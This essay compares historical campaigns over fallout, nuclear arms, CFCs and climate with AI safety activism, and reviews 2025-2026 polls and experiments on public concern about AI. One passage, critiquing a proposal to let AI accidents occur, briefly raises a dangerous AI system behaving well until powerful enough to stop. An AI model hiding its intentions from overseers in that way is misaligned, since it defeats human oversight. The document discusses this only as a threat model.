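| Harm | Radioactive strontium in milk and children's bones | Nuclear war | Skin cancer and cataracts | Heat, drought, floods, rising seas |
| Who organised | Scientists, mothers, peace groups | Peace groups, then churches and unions | Chemists, environmental groups, officials | Scientists, environmental groups, school pupils |
| Against whom | The American, Soviet and British governments | The American and Soviet governments | A few chemical companies | Fossil fuel producers, heavy industry and governments |
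| Leverage | Votes and publicity | Votes and referendums | Purchases and the threat of national laws | Votes and purchases, against opponents with influence in most large parties |
| What changed | Three governments moved their tests underground | Arms talks began sooner, but no freeze followed | Producers gave up the chemicals | Some taxes, subsidies and rules, while emissions stayed above their 1990 level |

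### Fallout in milk and teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to eight million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was about fifteen million. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts that the fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The accident drew worldwide attention to fallout, but a family in Missouri still could not tell whether any of it had reached them.

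Strontium-90, which nuclear explosions produce, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on pasture, cows eat it, and children who drink their milk absorb it into their bones and teeth. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested measuring it in baby teeth, which children lose anyway. The Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists, doctors, clergy and other St Louis residents had just founded, took up the idea. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, volunteers had collected more than 300,000 teeth by 1969, and each child who gave one received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that St Louis children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. Although the survey could not show that any particular child would fall ill, it gave parents a measure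 of their children's exposure to a danger nobody could see.

Women Strike for Peace grew out of a meeting in a Washington home in September 1961. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) describes how the organisers used telephone trees and chain letters to call a one-day strike for 1 November. The organisers estimated that 50,000 women in 60 cities took part, but the group's own historian, Amy Swerdlow, could not verify that figure. The NYC Nuclear Archive records that the strikers in New York went to the Atomic Energy Commission, the American mission to the United Nations and the Soviet embassy, so they made demands of both superpowers.

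Most of the strikers were white, middle-class housewives, and their one-day strike put no economic pressure on either government. Their leverage came from their votes and their respectability, which made them hard to attack. They also kept no membership list that investigators could seize. When the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists, summoned 14 of them in December 1962, supporters brought their children and handed the witnesses roses, and the hearings made the congressmen look foolish.

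The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later credited the women, another peace group called SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling with persuading Kennedy. There were other causes too. Kennedy had taken office promising to end testing, and according to Salem Press, both he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, saw the need for a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

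The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, finds that protest had its main effect earlier, under President Eisenhower. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other proposals, and pressure at home and abroad convinced his administration that it had to address nuclear testing first. Knopf concludes that protesters had little influence on the terms once serious talks began. The treaty's contents support this conclusion, since governments had worked for years on a complete ban before they settled for one that allowed underground tests (National Security Archive, 2003).

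After the treaty, the United States exploded far more bombs underground than it ever had in the open air. According to PeaceVoice's opinion article *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within about four years. The treaty reduced the harm that parents could measure but left the arms race almost untouched. Women Strike for Peace turned its attention to Vietnam. A movement that recruits people through a visible symptom can lose most of them when the symptom goes away.

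### The nuclear freeze and the historians

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, published a four-page proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union should stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking their own government to stop alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the halt applied to both sides. That November, voters in western Massachusetts approved the idea in 59 of 62 towns. Many of those towns also voted for Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up.

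Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that nearly a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour. Reagan said foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that Moscow was running it. E. P. Thompson had expected governments to make such accusations against any movement confined to one bloc.

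Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House of Representatives chose a mild text backed by Reagan over the freeze by 204 votes to 202, after the White House had telephoned or written to nearly every wavering member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. But members had added so many qualifications that, according to Voteview's summary in *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, nothing in it would prevent the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* noted that both supporters and opponents claimed victory. The Senate rejected a similar resolution, and Reagan easily won a second term in 1984.

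Wittner nevertheless counts the campaign as a success. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors had negotiated. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985, often met Western campaigners and said he had absorbed their demands into his thinking. In 1987 the two leaders agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, and by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons.

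Other historians give the movement less credit for the same events. William Inboden argues that Reagan's combination of pressure and conciliation was indispensable. Reviewers disagreed about that claim in a round table from SHAFR (2023), the society for historians of American foreign relations. Peterson (2018), in a review of *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War*, suggests that activists may have seemed influential only because Reagan already hated nuclear weapons. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) contends that the arms reductions supported American military superiority, which would have given Washington its own reasons to sign.

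White House papers show at least that officials were worried. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, quotes an aide who warned in April 1982 that the freeze was likely to crowd out every public issue except jobs. Another aide wanted to adopt the campaign's language to absorb its supporters. Maar thinks this strategy largely worked, helped by Reagan's March 1983 announcement of a missile shield and by politicians who ran on the freeze and then diluted it.

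Stan Riveles, a retired arms negotiator, said at an event described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* that Reagan's early offer to remove all medium-range missiles from both sides was a ploy. According to him, officials expected the Soviets to refuse, and hoped the refusal would reconcile the public to new American missiles. Riveles meant this to correct Wittner, who had presented policy-makers as beleaguered. But in 1987 Gorbachev accepted essentially the offer that had been made to placate the public, and it became a treaty.

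Knopf's view of the freeze fits these facts best. He finds that the movement got the Reagan administration to negotiate earlier than it had intended, but never got its own proposal adopted. At its height, from 1982 to 1983, the movement won talks but no treaty. The treaties came after 1985, when the movement was shrinking and the Soviet Union had a new leader, Gorbachev. Wittner can reply that the movement had influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev's statements support this, although he also had good reason to flatter the western public.

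### Spray cans and DuPont

Consumers had more leverage than usual in the case of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). After chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone, environmental groups asked Americans to stop buying aerosol cans. Shoppers could easily switch to roll-on deodorant, and many did. In 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs. The federal government banned nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* records.

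The boycott could not reduce the use of CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and factory solvents, for which shoppers had no easy replacement. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply in the late 1970s. The company had promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Its chairman told a trade magazine that the ozone-depletion theory was "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes after 1980, when new regulation looked less likely.

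In 1986 DuPont changed its position and called for an international agreement to limit CFCs. The chemical companies said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* (1997) that DuPont was also pursuing profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had identified promising alternatives. An American law alone would have shifted sales to foreign rivals, but a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that only a few companies could make. In its own statement, DuPont cited "significant trade and economic equity questions" as a reason for countries to act together.

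The dates partly support both sides. In 1986 scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica, so new science can't fully explain DuPont's change of position. But on 4 March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

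Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a ban. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projected that the ozone layer would recover over most of the world by about 2040. Consumers started the move away from CFCs, but the threat of national laws and the prospect of selling a replacement did more to complete it.

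### Why climate campaigners meet opponents in both parties

No single product represents fossil fuel in the way the spray can represented CFCs. Matto Mildenberger, a political scientist, describes a further obstacle in *Carbon Captured* (2020), which compares Norway, Australia and the United States. Companies that depend on fossil fuels have influence in right-wing parties, while unions in the same industries have influence in left-wing parties, a pattern he calls "double representation". Voters who replace one party with the other therefore replace one set of carbon-dependent interests with another, and much of the conflict over climate policy takes place inside parties.

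In Australia, both main parties promised in the 2007 election to make polluters pay for carbon emissions. By the end of 2009, opponents of the plan in the centre-right Liberal Party had removed their leader, who supported it, by one vote. The Labor Party, which includes steel and mining unions, passed a carbon price in 2011. Paul Howes, who led the Australian Workers' Union, threatened to withdraw the union's support if the policy eliminated even one steel job. The government gave the most exposed industries free permits for up to 94.5 per cent of their average emissions and promised steel makers another A$300 million. The price took effect in July 2012, and a new centre-right government repealed it two years later.

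Climate laws can pass despite double representation, as in Norway, which taxed carbon in 1991, well before most countries. Mildenberger argues that unions and employers there could accept early action because they helped write the policy and shifted much of its cost away from heavy industry. His cases raise a difficulty for Matthew Huber's hope that energy workers will lead the move away from fossil fuels, because the unions had the leverage Huber describes but often used it to protect their members' existing jobs.

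Mildenberger and Michaël Aklin also question whether free riding between countries is the main problem for climate policy. If it were, governments would hold back until others acted. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they find little evidence of this and conclude that climate policy mostly depends on whether its domestic winners or losers prevail. If they are right, a campaign in one country can make progress without waiting for other countries.

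### How national campaigns reached worldwide dangers

These campaigns needed enough people in the right country to influence the few governments or companies that could stop the danger, and never had to organise everyone it threatened. American and British voters could punish two of the three governments that produced nearly all the nuclear fallout. The nuclear freeze campaign had to persuade only two governments, though it had almost no way to put pressure on the Soviet government until a leader who wanted to listen came to power. American shoppers and legislators could influence a quarter of the world's CFC production through DuPont alone.

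France and China did not sign the test ban treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Each test avoided still reduced people's exposure to fallout, so a few holdouts mattered less than they might for a danger that one careless producer could release. Richard Heede's research lets climate campaigners name major carbon producers too, but many of these are state companies that foreign voters cannot influence. There are fewer frontier AI developers, which makes AI look more like ozone than climate, but campaigners in Washington have little influence over a developer in Beijing.

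Both clear successes let the opponent keep operating, which probably also mattered. Weapons laboratories could move their tests underground, and DuPont could sell other chemicals. The freeze campaign asked two governments to stop adding to their arsenals altogether. Moscow publicly endorsed a mutual freeze, but the Reagan administration rejected it. AI companies may similarly accept a rule about how they build or test a model long before they accept a halt.

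Four cases can only suggest such patterns, and people remember these four because a large movement formed or a treaty followed. Antibiotic resistance killed about 1.27 million people in 2019, Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* (2022), but it has never led to large marches. American regulators began to take lead out of petrol in the 1970s without a mass movement behind them. A fair test of what movements achieve would have to include both kinds of case, and nobody has a complete list of the dangers people did not organise against. Even in the remembered cases, we can't test what would have happened in 1963 without the Cuban missile crisis or in 1987 without Gorbachev.

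### When a disaster leads to reform

The *Lucky Dragon* and the hole over Antarctica drew attention that campaigners could not have generated themselves. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such occurrences focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that worse could follow, are concentrated in one place or group, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. Because the news reaches everyone at about the same time, companies and agencies lose their usual chance to define the problem before anyone else hears of it.

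Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that attention alone seldom changes much. Organised groups of American geologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had few such advocates, so Congress tended to pay for repairs and do little more. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law within 18 months, but its members had been debating proposals for one since the 1970s. A disaster helps people who already have a proposal and allies in the legislature. Where there are no such people, officials can blame an operator, make a minor repair and wait for press coverage to fade.

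The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 killed nobody and released little radiation, but it led to stricter training for operators, better emergency plans and a new inspection body that the industry set up itself. Orders for new nuclear plants in America had collapsed before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. The accident probably made a recovery harder, but it did not start the decline, although people often blame it for the thirty or so years in which utilities ordered no more plants.

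Chernobyl, in April 1986, was far worse, and its fallout crossed much of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. France, which got about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear plants, kept using them. Italy had only a few reactors and could give them up without much trouble. How much an accident changes depends partly on how many people already rely on the technology that failed.

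If accidents can bring about reform, preventing small ones might make reform less likely. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne make this argument about AI in *AI Survival Stories*. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use one to win a ban on research into dangerous systems than to keep preventing them. Sterri and Skjelbred object in *Automation and Its Discontents* that this would raise the chance of serious harm to people now for the sake of a ban that may never come and may prove unnecessary. They write that Cappelen and colleagues offer no argument that this is permissible.

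The objection applies to allowing an accident, so it doesn't count against the doctors who toured West Virginia to draw lessons from the Farmington explosion, which they had done nothing to make more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that the plan would work. A company can present an AI accident that kills a few people as a fault it has already repaired, while an accident too severe to explain away might come too late for any reform. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was so powerful that it no longer needed to, in which case there would be no warning. And campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would struggle to win people's trust afterwards.

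Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on job losses instead. They expect that rapid automation could turn unions in many countries against advanced AI, and that a ban won to protect jobs would also protect humanity. The losses would have to come quickly, because workers who lose their jobs gradually may blame themselves. They therefore suggest that people worried about AI might oppose measures that ease the effects of job losses, at least for a while. They admit that this is "ethically dubious", but consider it less so than allowing accidents, because we usually let firms replace workers with machines.

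That defence is weak. We may accept a firm's right to automate because we expect most people to gain eventually, but someone who opposes unemployment benefit so that workers will suffer and revolt is using their suffering as a tool. Sterri and Skjelbred also concede that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian parties and make international agreement harder. Unions might not ask for the ban, either. Australia's steel unions settled for protection of their industry, and a union of office workers could likewise accept job guarantees and leave AI research alone.

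### The 3.5 per cent rule

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examined 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones about 26 per cent. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed when at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Campaigners often say that a movement wins once it reaches that share, but by 2020 Chenoweth had found two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, and warned people not to treat the figure as a law.

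A crowd that large may be a sign of success more than its cause, because a movement that can bring out one person in thirty usually has many more supporters at home. It also threatens a dictator because soldiers ordered to shoot may see relatives in the crowd, and if they and the civil servants stop obeying, the government falls. A safety rule, by contrast, depends on legislators to write and pass it, and on inspectors to enforce it for decades against companies that would like it weakened.

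The 3.5 per cent figure applies poorly to the movements against nuclear weapons. If the organisers' estimate is right, about 0.03 per cent of Americans took part in the women's strike of November 1961, and the strikers got much of what they wanted in under two years. The New York march of 1982 drew about 0.4 per cent, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its arsenal. An American campaign would need about 12 million people to reach 3.5 per cent today, and a Chinese developer could still ignore them.

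## What surveys show about public concern over AI

Far more than 3.5 per cent of Americans dislike AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March 2026, found that 26 per cent felt positive about AI and 46 per cent felt negative. Only the Democratic Party and Iran rated worse among the subjects polled, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In the same poll, 57 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 per cent thought the opposite. At the midterm elections on 3 November, two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports.

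### Why a majority can have little effect

Surveys measure the direction of opinion (which side people take) and its strength (how intensely they hold it) much better than they measure its salience.

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, a modest majority of Americans called AI bad for society, and they were much more likely to feel strongly than those who called it good. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent called AI bad, including 17 per cent who called it extremely bad, while 42 per cent called it good, including only 2 per cent who called it extremely good. This difference in strength of feeling ought to help AI's opponents.

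Public concern over AI helps people trying to act against its dangers only if it affects votes. Suppose that 660 of a district's 1,000 voters think AI does more harm than good, but only ten choose a candidate for that reason. A congressman who sides with the AI companies risks ten votes. If the companies' advertising wins him fifteen, he gains votes overall, although two-thirds of his voters disagree with him. In a race decided by eight votes, those ten people could defeat him, but only if they knew how he had voted and his opponent promised something different.

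### What 56 per cent of voters meant

After the midterms, a claim circulated that 56 per cent of voters had called AI and data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on) crucial or a major factor in their vote. The figure probably comes from the exit poll that the research firm SSRS ran for a consortium of television networks and the Associated Press, which The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* describes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from that poll that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. A voter could give that answer because of a data centre planned nearby, without having an opinion about the risks of AI models.

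Voters could also call more than one issue a major factor. About nine in ten called government corruption one, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), so 56 per cent is rather low by comparison.

AI is almost absent from the results when voters have to pick a single issue. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that in CNN's exit poll, 39 per cent chose the economy, 32 per cent democracy, 14 per cent immigration, 8 per cent health care, 4 per cent foreign policy and 3 per cent crime. Those shares add up to 100 per cent, so either AI was not on the list or almost nobody chose it.

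Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, did offer AI as an option, and its founder, Brent Buchanan, said at a webinar that it came last, at 1 per cent, among the things that drove people's votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, the same voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Politicians can therefore regulate AI without annoying many voters, but they will lose few votes if they leave it alone.

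Other surveys also found that people rank AI below other concerns. Blue Rose Research (2026) placed AI 29th of 39 issues in importance early in the year, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous twelve months. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

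Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Through 2025, technology of any kind seldom made up more than about 1% of answers.

Questions that allow only one answer probably understate AI's importance, though. A voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living". The Seismic researchers think people see AI as one of several pressures making life less secure. At the webinar where Buchanan spoke, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, similarly described voters who weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt that the world was slipping out of their control. If so, AI can add to the vote against the government of the day even when those voters make no demand about AI.

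News reports on the exit polls are also not all independent of one another. SSRS (2025) listed ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and the Associated Press as clients for the previous year's elections, so when several networks report the same mood, they may be describing the same voters' answers.

### How wording changes the answer

In April, seven weeks after the NBC survey, Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that 43 per cent viewed AI favourably and 54 per cent unfavourably. The favourable share was higher than NBC's by about a sixth of voters, mainly because the two polls offered different answers. NBC lets people say they feel neutral, and 28 per cent of its sample took neither side, compared with 3 per cent of Fox's.

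The same thing happened when the pollsters asked which party would handle AI better. Voters in Fox's poll chose the Democrats by 51 to 46 per cent. In NBC's poll, 20 per cent chose the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats, but another 33 per cent said neither party was doing well and 24 per cent said they were about the same. Most voters had no settled view of the parties on AI, which Fox's question did not capture.

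The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and was 50 per cent in June 2025. NBC's figures for 2026 were higher, at 57 per cent in March and two-thirds in November, but they are not clear evidence of a further rise because the questions and the groups polled differed. The March poll asked about risks and benefits, while the November exit poll, which covered only people who voted, asked about harm and help.

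The Seismic Foundation's researchers wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60 per cent in various polls, and they cited the foundation's own survey as one of them. This contradicts a claim, which has alarmed some campaigners, that the foundation found such concern had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The researchers describe only one round of fieldwork, in June 2025, so the 67 per cent figure presumably came from a different survey. People will answer differently when asked whether AI might escape human control than when asked whether that is among their main worries. Unless both surveys asked the same question, the fall is not good evidence that people stopped worrying.

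Concern did not collapse in YouGov's polls either. In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and in mid-2025, 43 per cent did.

### Which harms worry people

The October poll asked Americans how likely various harms were. The table gives the percentage who saw a high risk of each.

| Harm | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
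|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73 | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65 | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| Economic inequality grows | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Humans become extinct | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

A third of adults see a high risk of human extinction from AI, yet AI ranks last among the reasons for a vote. It would probably rank higher if they held this belief as firmly as their beliefs about everyday matters such as rent. Some of them probably do, but see nothing they could do about the risk. Others may only be agreeing that the idea sounds frightening.

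Fear of job losses is more widespread, but many people fear for other people's jobs rather than their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. In a Fox poll of November 2025, 58 per cent of voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created within five years, and 10 per cent thought the opposite. Yet Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reports that, among those with jobs, 12 per cent were extremely concerned about losing their own to AI and 29 per cent were not concerned at all. Just over half said AI was good for their current job. People who expect widespread job losses but feel safe at work have less reason to join a union over AI than the headline figures suggest, though that could change quickly if layoffs reached their own workplace.

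In the same Fox poll, parents were more likely than people without children to call AI good for society and for their own lives. Their worry is narrower. In Seismic's survey, about seven in ten parents feared that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. News about children can also draw attention that warnings about extinction have not. According to Seismic, people hardly ever searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

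More people unite against data centres than against AI itself, but their reasons vary. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed having a data centre built in their community, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans. When people explained their views in their own words, 28 per cent of answers mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life, 13 per cent distrust of AI or its industry, and 10 per cent higher utility bills. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the past year.

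People may not give their real reasons for opposing data centres, however. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Some opponents may mainly dislike AI and mention water because it sounds more respectable at a public meeting. If the opposition is really about water or power lines, it should fade when a company recycles its water or pays for its own lines. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* argues that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms. If residents accepted that and still opposed a data centre, distrust of AI would be a better explanation than concern about water.

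### Who the worried are

Voters aged 18 to 34 were the group most hostile to AI in NBC's survey. Among them, negative views outnumbered positive ones by 44 percentage points. Among women under 50 the gap was 41 points. Men over 50 were slightly favourable, by 2 points, as were voters the pollsters classed as upper-class. The October poll found a smaller difference by age, with 65 per cent of adults under 30 calling AI bad for society against 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Young Americans are also the least likely to vote in midterm elections, so the group that most dislikes AI has less electoral influence than its size would otherwise give it.

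Opinion also differs by class. In Fox's April poll, 54 per cent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, compared with 43 per cent of all voters, while 60 per cent of women without a college degree viewed it unfavourably. Seismic also found that women and poorer people were more worried than others across the five countries it surveyed. This counts against Jedlička's suggestion that threatened professionals might lead a revolt, because people with degrees and high incomes have so far been among those most favourable to AI. They may change their minds if AI takes their work, but there was no sign of this in the surveys by 2026.

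Party affects Americans' views of AI more than it did a few years ago, though less than it affects their views on most issues. In NBC's survey, 56 per cent of Democrats viewed AI negatively and 20 per cent positively, compared with 48 and 26 per cent of independents. Republicans split evenly, at 33 per cent each. Republicans share the fear of hacking and lost jobs, but most don't expect AI to increase inequality. A campaign about AI that focuses on billionaires therefore appeals to two-thirds of Democrats and about a third of Republicans, and could turn a concern that both parties share into a left-wing one.

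People who worry about AI are best understood as several overlapping groups. A young woman who expects never to get a first job and a retired farmer who doesn't want a substation beside his field might vote the same way on a data centre, but neither necessarily supports a limit on how companies train AI models.

Differences between countries are larger still. Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025 and found that half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans. Pew did not include China, but Ipsos did in a 2024 survey, in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of Americans said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole, and Americans who fit that description are also the most favourable to AI in their country.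 People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. These problems probably exaggerate the 44-point gap but are unlikely to account for all of it. The surveys therefore provide no evidence that public alarm will restrain AI development in China as much as in the United States.

### Costs, counter-arguments and conduct

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But slower development has no obvious downside for the person answering, and fewer might agree if the rules added $20 a month to a bill or delayed a medicine. CBS's earlier polling found that more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, so some opponents of data centres presumably know they are turning down money. However, respondents didn't have to choose between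 that money and leaving the land empty.

Ordinary polls also record opinion before people have heard counterarguments. In Blue Rose's January survey of 8,559 people, 39 per cent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, 18 per cent were optimistic and 29 per cent were not sure. The unsure could make either view the more common one, and the industry has money to spend on persuading them. Buchanan's focus groups suggest that persuasion may not be easy. When he told participants that data centres help to run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. A few conversations can't show how people would respond to a year of advertising. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people arguments from both sides and then ask them again some weeks later.

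People's stated views of AI also differ from how they act as customers. In the NBC survey, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 56 per cent had used it in the previous two months, so at least 13 per cent must have both held that view and used AI. A boycott would need people like them to stop using it, though some may have had to use it at work.

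## Experiments on what moves people to act

Two people who dislike AI equally may differ in whether they do anything about it. Psychologists have studied that difference for decades, mostly in groups with a grievance against somebody, such as women, students or union members. In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 182 results from this research. People were more likely to act together if they thought their group was suffering an injustice, if they believed the group could change things, and if belonging to it mattered to them.

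The average correlations were 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for belief in the group's power (which psychologists call efficacy) and 0.38 for identity, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Each factor alone accounts for only 12 to 14 per cent of the differences between people (the square of its correlation), though that is a solid result for psychology. Many of the studies asked people what they intended to do but never checked whether they did it.

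*Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)* reports that anger about an injustice predicted action better than the judgement that one existed. It also reports that people need to believe in the group's power more than in their own. This partly answers Olson's argument that a selfish member stays at home because her help changes nothing, since many people apparently ask what "we" can do instead. Identity also affects action indirectly, according to *When social movements fail or succeed*. A nurse who thinks of herself as a nurse is quicker to resent a cut in nurses' pay and to believe that nurses could reverse it.

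A danger that threatens everyone can still make people angry if they blame a company for it, and a campaign can give them hope by winning something. The main thing missing is a shared identity, because the threatened group has no outsiders and few people think about being human when they decide how to spend their time. But other identities also count, and *From who we are to what we are willing to do* emphasises politicised ones, which people acquire as activists for a group's cause. Someone can come to see herself as a campaigner against dangerous AI, much as others see themselves as environmentalists. Her group then includes only the people who joined, who are far fewer than the people in danger.

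### What a message can change

People who want to mobilise the public wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which ranked jobs and children above existential risk. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their result differs from their own experience, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger drew them into the field.

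Researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Over two days in October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

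This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them important. It can't show how strong any message is, since one must come first even if the reader cares about none of the four. The study also didn't require participants to take any action. It tested only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of what one could say, and a single sentence can affect a whole theme's result, as an unpopular line about a chatbot therapist did for mental health. The abstract ranks existential risk last in every demographic group, but the detailed results rank it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so young people may be somewhat more open to the subject.

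The finding on jobs is also less helpful to campaigners than it looks, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the risk with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, tested a longer list of harms in a randomised trial published in March 2026. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern and almost no participation. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about various harms of AI. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job loss and 38 for harm to relationships. More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation.

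The British and American results are similar for extinction but differ for jobs. The American themes did not include the environment, so we can't tell whether it would have outperformed jobs there too. The economist Abel Brodeur reports an online experiment in which negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation, and having a scientist rather than a journalist deliver them made little difference.

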